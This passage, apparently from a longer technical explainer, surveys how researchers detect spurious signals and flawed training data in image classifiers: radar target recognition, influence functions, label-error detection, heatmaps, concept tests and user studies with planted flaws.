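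The same experiment showed a limit of Shapley values. ResNet relied more on the vehicle than on the background, while EfficientNet relied on the two about equally, yet ResNet lost far more accuracy when the ground changed. The background's share shows that a model relies on the ground, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy the model will lose in a new place. The loss depends on what the new ground looks like and which vehicles the model confuses it with. Tests with random noise don't predict the loss either, because real ground has roads, buildings and trees. Developers need test images from the place where they intend to use the model.

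In a 2026 AAAI symposium paper, *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan similarly argues that MSTAR is excellent for learning to build radar classifiers but poor for checking whether they will work in the field, since every image has one centered vehicle and little clutter. He reports that a network's accuracy fell from 93% on MSTAR to 41% on a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR. This evidence is harder to use because he lists military vehicles such as the T-62 tank among the classes in both collections, while Liu and colleagues, who made ATRNet-STAR, describe it as a collection of 40 other types, and Shaya describes them all as civilian. The two accuracy figures also cover different numbers of classes, seven and ten.

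In Shaya's experiments on ATRNet-STAR, a network shown only the background scored 63.3% on the collection's ordinary test, against 2.5% for guessing. It did so even though the collection has five kinds of scene, which should make the background less useful. The test splits the images at random, so the training and test sets can both contain views of the same vehicle from almost the same direction, with the same ground around it.

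The collection also has a test for new places, in which developers train on sandstone and bare soil and test on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. When he hid everything outside an 80-pixel square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The ground had contributed to the network's errors, but hiding it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The ground's full effect may be larger, because a typical vehicle fits in a 45-pixel box, so the square still contained plenty of ground.

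### Why displayed confidence gives no warning

An operator in the field can't retrain a network or compute Shapley values, but many systems display a confidence figure beside each answer. A US Air Force trial suggests that this figure can stay high even when the training data does not suit the situation. Defense One reported the trial in December 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, quoting Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. On the new data, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

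Simpson blamed the training data. This is a brief account by one official, with no count of images or explanation of how the program calculated its confidence. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the trial can't show how much the angle alone mattered.

Shaya tested the radar's angle separately, using the same number of training images each time. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on new images from that angle. Their average accuracy fell to 58% when the angle differed by 15°, 39% with a 30° difference and 26% with a 45° difference. A change of angle can therefore lower accuracy this much even when the sensor stays the same.

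A classifier can report high confidence despite such poor accuracy because it usually calculates confidence by comparing the scores of the classes it was trained on. If one score is far above the rest, confidence is high, even when the image is unlike anything in the training data. In the earlier hospital tag example, 95% of the patients without a tag at the first hospital were healthy, so a model that used only the tag could correctly report 95% confidence in "healthy" for each of them. At a hospital without tags, it would report the same figure for every patient, however many of them had the disease. Nothing on the operator's screen would show that the figure was based on the first hospital's data and no longer applied.

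The answers may not look suspicious either. Shaya trained networks with images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and left out that angle for the other ten, as might happen when a military's reference library has gaps. With a 45° gap, the networks correctly identified only 9.0% of images of those ten types and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 types they had seen at that angle. When no type had images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6%, so an operator would see a system that worked fairly well and sometimes named the wrong vehicle. Shaya calls these errors confident, but he did not measure confidence scores.

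His proposed safeguard uses information from outside the classifier. A radar system normally records its viewing angle, so software can compare that angle with the ones in the training images for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An operator could act on this warning in seconds, provided the developers had recorded the training angles. Unfamiliar ground is harder to flag this way because, unlike viewing angle, it can't be described by a single number.

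## Tracing a wrong prediction to the training examples behind it

Heatmaps and Shapley values show which parts of an input a classifier used, but not where in the training data it learned to use them. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses influence functions to estimate how much each training example affected a particular prediction. If a few bad records among thousands caused a wrong prediction, these estimates can help people find them.

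One of Koh and Liang's test cases was a model that predicts whether a diabetic patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. The training data covered about 20,000 patients from more than 100 American hospitals, with 127 features for each, such as age, length of stay and test results. Only 24 patients were children under ten, and three of them had returned to hospital. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. It misclassified many of the children in the test set.

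Koh and Liang picked a random child whom the model had misclassified and estimated how much each training record influenced that prediction. The four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential record. The three who had returned to hospital contributed to the error, while the fourth counteracted it. Looking at the model's largest weights would not have revealed this cause, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

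None of the four records was wrong, but they were a poor sample of children. Deleting them as bad data would have left the model with no information about children. The ranking identified these records, but a person still had to notice what they had in common and work out that the model needed more records of children.

### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a record's influence is to delete the record, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every patient would take 20,000 training runs. An influence function estimates these changes from a single trained model.

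Training adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to minimize the average loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out. Deleting one example, *z*, removes its pull, so the parameters move until the others balance again. The formula estimates how far they move and what that does to the loss on a test case:

change in test loss from deleting *z* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(test)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*z*)

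Here *n* is the number of training examples. The other parts are easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇*L*(*z*), the training loss gradient, measures how fast the loss on *z* changes as each parameter changes. It is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well.
- *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the missing pull into a movement of the parameters. Where many other examples hold a parameter in place, the loss curves sharply and the movement is small.
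- ∇*L*(test), the test loss gradient, converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test case.

A positive result means that deleting *z* would make the prediction worse. The four children probably had so much influence because the training data included few other children to offset their effect on the weight the model gave to being a child.

Suppose a much simpler model gives every child the same chance of returning, θ. Its loss for a child is ½(θ − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the child returned and 0 otherwise. Training on the four children gives θ = 0.75, and the curvature is 1. For a test child who did not return, the loss is 0.281 and its gradient is 0.75. For a training child who returned, the gradient is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so deleting that child should change the test loss by ¼ × 0.75 × 1 × (−0.25) = −0.047.

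| Deleted record | Training gradient | Estimated change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child who returned | −0.25 | −0.047 | −0.059 |
| The child who did not | 0.75 | +0.141 | +0.219 |

The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because the formula assumes that deleting an example is a tiny change, and removing one child in four from the data is a large one.

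The Hessian takes the most computation because it has a row and a column for every parameter. It has about 16,000 entries for a model with 127 weights, but a trillion for a network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of *H*⁻¹ and the test gradient once per test case. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and one multiplication.

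They checked the estimates by deleting examples and retraining the model. For a logistic regression that recognized handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the real changes. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86.

### Searching for wrong labels

Influence functions can also help a reviewer find mislabelled examples. Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails, reversed the spam label on a random 10% of them, and simulated a reviewer who checked emails and corrected the reversed labels. They ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the classifier's prediction for that same email. This influence is high when the other emails give little support to its label. The reviewer repaired the data faster in this order than by checking emails at random or starting with those with the highest loss. But the errors were random, unlike the consistent ones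 in the tobacco archive, so most emails similar to a mislabelled one still had correct labels.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a method called confident learning to find naturally occurring label errors. The method needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities for examples it did not train on. It uses these to estimate how often examples of each class are labeled as another class, and from that the total number of errors. If the estimate is 500, it flags the 500 examples with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus that of the most likely alternative. For example, if the model assigns a picture labeled "cat" a 10% probability of being a cat and an 85% probability of being a dog, the margin is −0.75.

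Five online workers then examined each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they examined a sample. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The table covers six of the ten collections.

| Collection | Contents | Flags checked | Flags confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
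| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |

Across all ten collections, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, and it may be higher because nobody checked the examples that the software did not flag. Finding an error did not always reveal the correct label. In ImageNet, a majority of workers agreed on the software's suggested label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 errors. Many of the other pictures showed both the object named by the original label and the one the software suggested, or neither.

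Some of the false alarms were unusual examples with correct labels, such as an airplane photographed from inside the cockpit. A developer who automatically deleted everything the software flagged would lose some of the rare cases that a classifier most needs. Confident learning would also be the wrong tool for the hospital model, because the four children's labels were correct.

These errors can mislead a developer who is choosing between models. On the mislabelled examples, larger models reproduced the original labels more often than smaller ones, but matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on the whole test sets. On ImageNet, however, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled examples became 6% more prevalent.

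### Why the estimates are fragile for deep networks

Logistic regression suits the influence formula because its loss has a single minimum. A deep network's loss has many minima, and retraining may end at a different one. The loss can also curve so sharply that a straight-line estimate quickly becomes inaccurate. In addition, the Hessian is so large that software can only approximate its inverse.

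Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimated influence with the effect of retraining for networks of different sizes. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 in ResNet-50, which has millions. Leaving out weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51 in a tiny network for classifying flowers. Even within one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, so a developer who checks the method on one prediction can't assume it works for the next.

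On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both images they tried, but the comparison was unreliable. When they continued training on all the data for two more passes, the loss on one of those images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one picture out of 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, therefore examined how researchers validate the estimates.

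Tracing a prediction to training examples is difficult partly because training is random. A network starts from random parameters and sees the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the whole range of models that training might produce. In one of the paper's experiments, deleting a certain example barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from one run to the next, an effect that a measure based on the average would have missed.

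Measuring such effects takes a lot of computing. *LoRIF* (2026) describes checking influence estimates for just 50 passages of text by training one model on all the data and 50 more that each leave out a different passage. The procedure trains each model from 50 random starting points, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

### What current methods can predict

Newer methods replace the original formula. TracIn adds up gradients recorded at different points during training, TRAK compresses the gradients to make the calculation practical for large models, and datamodels are fitted to the results of retraining on many subsets of the data. The largest reported gain in accuracy comes from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which is designed to explain one specific model. The method fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the same data always produce the same model. It then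 works backward through every training step to calculate exactly how the test loss would respond to a small change in each example's weight.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method's predictions by deleting random sets of training examples, retraining, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. With 1% of the data deleted, the correlation was 0.96 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as the share of deleted data approached 20%.

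Explaining one prediction takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, which came to about 15 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network. This is practical for investigating a few serious errors. But the method requires the training data, the code and the ability to rerun the training, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't use it. Some training procedures also need adjusting before the method will work.

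Even a perfect estimate of each example's influence could miss a spurious signal that many examples share. In the earlier hospital example, 475 X-rays of diseased patients had a tag. If a developer deleted any one of them, the retrained model would still use the tag, so each X-ray would appear to have almost no influence. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that ranking examples one at a time ignores interactions between them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model that accounts for these interactions by learning from the results of training on different subsets. On controlled reasoning tasks, it predicted the results for new subsets better than simpler methods, including one that gives each example a fixed score.

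Predicting the effect of deleting training examples is also a different task from finding the examples responsible for an error. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that, because retraining is noisy, a method can agree well with the results of retraining without being better at finding the right examples.

### When the spurious signal is missing from the picture

Training examples can expose a fault that a heatmap of the test image can't show. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep. On test pictures without the square, the network often classified sheep as cows. For one of these errors, a common type of heatmap called Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the missing square. A radiologist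 at the hospital without tags would face the same problem.

Bacha and George then ranked the training pictures by how closely their gradients matched the test picture's in direction. The most influential pictures were of sheep with the red square. A heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to one training picture's influence highlighted the square. They used this simpler ranking partly because influence functions tended to return the same few unusual pictures for many different test images.

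The square was large, bright and always in the same place. A person looking at influential X-rays might not recognize a faint difference between scanners, even with a heatmap on each one.

### Showing training examples to people

A developer can use a list of influential examples to correct labels or collect more data, but an operator can only use it to judge whether to accept the current prediction. That can be difficult because influential examples may not resemble the input. When Koh and Liang examined a network that distinguished dogs from fish, some of the training pictures that most helped it recognize a fish were of dogs. Harmful examples may also look normal. Koh and Liang could reverse the network's prediction on 57% of the test pictures it had classified correctly by imperceptibly changing one of the 1,800 training pictures. They chose a separate change for each test picture.

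Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested an easier kind of list, the training pictures most similar to the input. They asked 320 non-experts whether a network had labeled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the network's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, while others saw the three training pictures from the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the input. One group's heatmap came from a program that highlights the main object in a picture without using the classifier.

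| Additional information | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The nearest pictures helped most on ImageNet, which contains many everyday objects. With dog breeds, they made people less accurate than they were when shown nothing extra. Someone who knows what a bee-eater looks like can see that three pictures of lorikeets don't match it, but someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart may find the similar pictures convincing. The pictures could therefore make an operator who knows little about the subject more likely to accept a wrong answer.

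The network's label was wrong for two thirds of the pictures in the study, including some that the researchers had altered to fool it. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is better than any group did on the dog pictures. Participants also judged only whether each label was right, so a person could answer correctly every time without learning anything about the quality of the training data.

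Developers may want a list that groups training examples. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), which reports interviews with six machine learning developers and an interactive study with 31 participants, identified this as one need. Grouping would suit the hospital model, where the useful finding was that the four most influential patients were all children.

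Another approach is to describe the training data as a whole. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, showed 27 people short questions and answers about how developers had collected the training data, whom it covered, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. Each participant considered four imaginary systems. Two systems, which recommended bail decisions and recognized facial expressions, had data with obvious faults such as small samples and unbalanced demographics. The other two, which assessed university applicants and identified speakers, had fairly balanced data.

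Participants trusted the systems with faulty data less, giving them a median score of 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31 for the others. Ratings did not differ significantly between people with and without machine learning experience. However, the same two systems always had the faulty data, so some of the difference in trust may reflect what people think of automated bail decisions. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and five participants said merely having the information made them trust the systems more. That would be a problem if a developer published a reassuring description of poor data.

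Participants spent an average of 31 minutes reading about the four systems and answering questions, or nearly eight minutes per system. An operator could not spend that long on every decision, but could do so once before starting to use a system. A doctor who read that the hospital model's training data included only four children would know to ignore its predictions for children, without seeing a list of influential records for each patient.

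## A test with planted flaws that users were not told about

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag on the horse photographs without looking for it. One such success can't show how often people miss flaws, because nobody counts the flaws that stay hidden. To measure that, researchers need to test models with known flaws on users who haven't been told about those flaws. Adebayo and colleagues built such models and asked 200 people to judge some of them.

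### How the researchers planted the flaws

They used three tasks. One was judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, with five classes and 12,282 training images. Another was grading arthritis from 0 to 4 in knee X-rays, with 5,778 training images. The third was telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task they picked one class and added a signal to its training images. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children who had not reached puberty.

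They then used the spurious score to sort the trained models into flawed and normal ones, so they knew which models an explanation should reveal as flawed.

The experiment depends on a distinction between known and unknown signals. A signal is known if the user already suspects it and can pick out images that contain it. It is unknown if the user has no particular suspicion, like the engineer who has to judge a finished arthritis model.

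### Measuring what heatmaps reveal

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heatmap, all based on the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes. One shows the gradient itself. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up as the image brightens from black. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient backward through the network.

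To compare heatmaps they used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They defined three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** compares a flawed model's heatmap for an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the heatmaps of a flawed and a normal model for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user looking at ordinary images would see nothing unusual about the flawed model.
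- **False alarm** compares the heatmaps of a flawed and a normal model for an image containing the signal. A high value is bad, because a user might reject a sound model. A second version compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

The table gives the results for the hospital tag.

| Task | Heatmap | Known-signal detection | Normal model against ideal | False alarm | Cause for concern |
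|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hand | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hand | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hand | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knee | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
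| Knee | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

When the tag was in the image, the flawed models' heatmaps marked it fairly well, but so did the heatmaps of normal models, which did not rely on it. On the dog pictures, the normal models' plain gradient heatmaps were closer to the ideal than those of the flawed models (0.76 against 0.71). Guided Backpropagation detected the tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms. For the blur, known-signal detection was only 0.13 to 0.35, so the heatmaps failed even when the researchers knew what to look for.

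The results for ordinary images are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps would not alert a user to an unknown signal. But nine of the twelve cause-for-concern values are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps of flawed and normal models did look different. The engineer could make little use of this difference because she has no normal version of her model for comparison. Even if she had one, she would need to know how much the heatmaps of two normal models usually differ.

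### Why a highlighted tag is weak evidence

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked at false alarms more closely in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures, but 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer indicated the class. Networks trained on the second version had an AUC of 0.89 on both.

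The researchers then drew heatmaps with five methods, including the relevance propagation that had exposed the horse tag. On average, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice as much importance as the rest of the picture, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while the watermark's role in training, as a clue or as noise, explained 2% or 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

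Clark and colleagues suspect that heatmaps mostly highlight whatever is bright or sharp-edged. To check this, they repeated the experiment with the color scale reversed, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures were the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

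These heatmaps were partly right, because a watermark can affect a model that never learned to use it as a clue. It covers part of the picture, and the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one (0.87 against 0.90). Clark and colleagues also ignored the sign of the importance scores, which would show whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". Still, a user who sees a highlighted watermark can't tell whether the training data taught the model to rely on it.

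Suppose one model in ten relies on a tag, and heatmaps highlight the tag for 95% of those models and for 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the heatmaps would highlight the tag for 95 flawed ones and 720 sound ones. If an auditor rejected every model with a highlighted tag, only about 12% of the rejected models would be flawed.

Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes with heatmaps, including the horse tag. The horse tag finding holds up because removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere changed the model's answers.

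### How a concept test works

A concept test starts from a feature that the user names. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known version, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether a model uses a hospital tag as evidence of disease, it works as follows:

1. The user collects images with the tag and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 examples of a concept.
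2. Software runs both sets through the network and records the outputs of the neurons in one layer, so that each image becomes a list of numbers.
3. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of lists. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing toward the tagged images, is the concept vector *v*.
4. For each image of a diseased patient, the software calculates how the "diseased" score would change if the neurons' outputs moved slightly in that direction:

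   sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the neurons' outputs) · *v*

5. The TCAV score is the fraction of those images for which the sensitivity is positive.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). For one X-ray, the "diseased" score rises by 2 for each unit of the first neuron's output and falls by 1 for each unit of the second's. The sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, which is positive, so this X-ray counts. For another X-ray, the score rises by 1 and falls by 2, so the sensitivity is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.0, which is negative, and the X-ray doesn't count. If 90 out of 100 X-rays count, the TCAV score is 0.9.

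Even a meaningless set of images will produce a vector, so the software repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discards the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The concept score doesn't measure the size of the effect. A tag that raised the class score slightly in every image would get a perfect 1, so a high concept score doesn't prove that removing the tag would change any prediction.

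Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on the hand X-rays for their planted signals and for six clinical concepts that a radiologist had annotated in the images. These concepts covered the finger joints, forearm bones and wrist, which doctors examine to judge a child's development. Testing for the tag or the stripes distinguished flawed models from normal ones, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but testing for the blur did not. Scores for the clinical concepts did not detectably differ between flawed and normal models, so a doctor who tested only those concepts would have had no reason to suspect a tag.

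### What people concluded from the explanations

Kim and colleagues had already found that heatmaps can mislead people who know which signal to consider. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written across them, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to see whether it relied more on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. They also showed heatmaps to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

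In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training examples. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

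| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, uninformed | Flawed model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people who hadn't been warned about flaws to reject the flawed models. Their median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw the concept test rejected the flawed models, with a median rating of 2. The warning didn't help people who saw only predictions and no explanation, as they rated flawed models 4 and normal ones 3.

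Among people who were not told about the flaws, the explanations lowered the median rating for flawed models from 4 to 3. Those who saw heatmaps or concept tests still gave normal models a median of 4. Those who saw influential examples gave normal models a 3 as well, so they seem to have become more cautious without getting better at telling the models apart. These medians are rough because the study divided 200 people's ratings among 16 combinations of model, explanation and prior information.

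The scale also measures willingness to recommend a model, which is different from noticing a flaw. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some people who gave a 3 may therefore have noticed the signal and not minded it.

Sixt and colleagues instead asked people which features a model used. They created pictures of two imaginary animals, made of blocks, that differed in leg position. In the training data, color was also a clue when the legs were ambiguous. Each participant used one of three aids to judge whether each of five named features was relevant to the model. After exclusions, 192 people remained.

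| Aid | Correct overall | Correct about color | Correct about background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pictures sorted by the model's score | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Pictures altered to change the model's score | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts that software had discovered | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The altered pictures made the color bias easier to find than a plain grid of pictures did, but they were not significantly better overall. They also led some people to conclude wrongly that the model used the background, because the software had changed it slightly along with the features that mattered.

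People who saw the discovered concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Each concept was a row of pictures with highlighted regions and no name. When the highlight covered the whole animal, people couldn't tell whether it referred to color, shape or posture. TCAV avoids this problem because the user has already named the concept, but that is also why it can't find an unknown signal.

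### Why an unknown signal stays hidden

A heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, just as Bacha and George's heatmap couldn't mark the missing red square. If the engineer's X-rays contain no tags, every heatmap will highlight only the knees. Even a large collection with a few tagged images may not help her much, because she may not open any of them. If 1% of the images have a tag and she opens 50 at random, she has about a 60% chance of seeing no tags.

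Training-example ranking has a similar limitation. Adebayo and colleagues found that when the test image contained the signal, a flawed model's most influential examples tended to contain it too. The user still has to choose such an image and notice what the examples share. Bacha and George's ranking revealed the square, but they had started from a picture that the model misclassified when the square was absent.

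The blur was hard to detect because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influence the model, but not which features of those parts matter. If the background of a dog picture is highlighted, a user might reasonably conclude that the model relies on grass. The blur's lack of a specific location can't fully explain the difficulty, though, because the concept test doesn't need a location and also missed the blur.

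Users also have to recognize a signal as suspicious when they see it. A person who has never read a knee X-ray may assume that a mark in the corner is there for a medical reason. Software that proposes suspicious signals could help people who don't already suspect one. Adebayo and colleagues tested one such program, ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts. ACE separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

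### Information that people can't perceive

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the conclusion that explanations are ineffective for unknown signals. They tested whether explanations contain any information about the flaw, whether or not a person can see it. For each planted signal (a square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 flawed models and 100 normal ones on simple computer-generated shapes. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a flawed model. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, where 50% is no better than guessing.

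| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training examples | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

For the 3D shapes, the flawed models could be identified from the heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even on images that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes. But Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would let a person recognize that the model was flawed.

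They also criticized the similarity measures. In a test with artificial heatmaps, ideal ones scored 1.000 for known-signal detection and pure noise scored 0.965, so the measure barely separated useless heatmaps from ideal ones. The divergence scores were 82% and 51%. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images have a similarity close to zero, which suggests that the measure depends heavily on how the heatmaps look and that a rule of thumb from one set may not work for another.

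This result shows that heatmaps of ordinary images can contain evidence of a flaw, as the weak similarity between flawed and normal models suggested. But the second classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted flaw, so it was not detecting an unknown signal. A developer who could build those models would already know which signal to suspect, and could instead add it to some images and compute the spurious score. The method would be more useful if a classifier trained on models with one signal could recognize models with a different one, but the published scores come from training and testing on the same signal.

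The study also included no human users, and its ranking of methods is quite different from that of the experiment with 200 people. Concepts contained the least information about the flaw in this study, but in that experiment the concept test was the only explanation that led informed people to reject a flawed model. The two studies used different concept methods, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, people may find a few named scores easier to act on than a heatmap with thousands of pixels.

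People can miss information even when an explanation shows it clearly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted region and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would answer A or B. Participants practiced for 20 rounds with feedback, then did 20 test rounds without it. The highlight overlapped the region that determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with 100% overlap, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so an operator may predict a model's answers correctly without knowing what they are based on.

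### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Visible planted flaws are probably easier to detect than most natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues added their signal to a whole class and kept only models that relied on it heavily. In the tobacco archive, the identification codes were on nearly every page and only loosely matched the document types. People who miss a tag that decides almost every prediction are unlikely to notice one that changes only a few close cases.

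On the other hand, an expert may guess a natural flaw. A radiologist knows that hospitals tag their X-rays and that sicker patients may go to particular hospitals, while people judging a dog-breed classifier have no similar reason to expect a hospital tag or stripes. The normal models may also have had natural flaws that the spurious score missed, so some apparent false alarms elsewhere in an image could be correct warnings.

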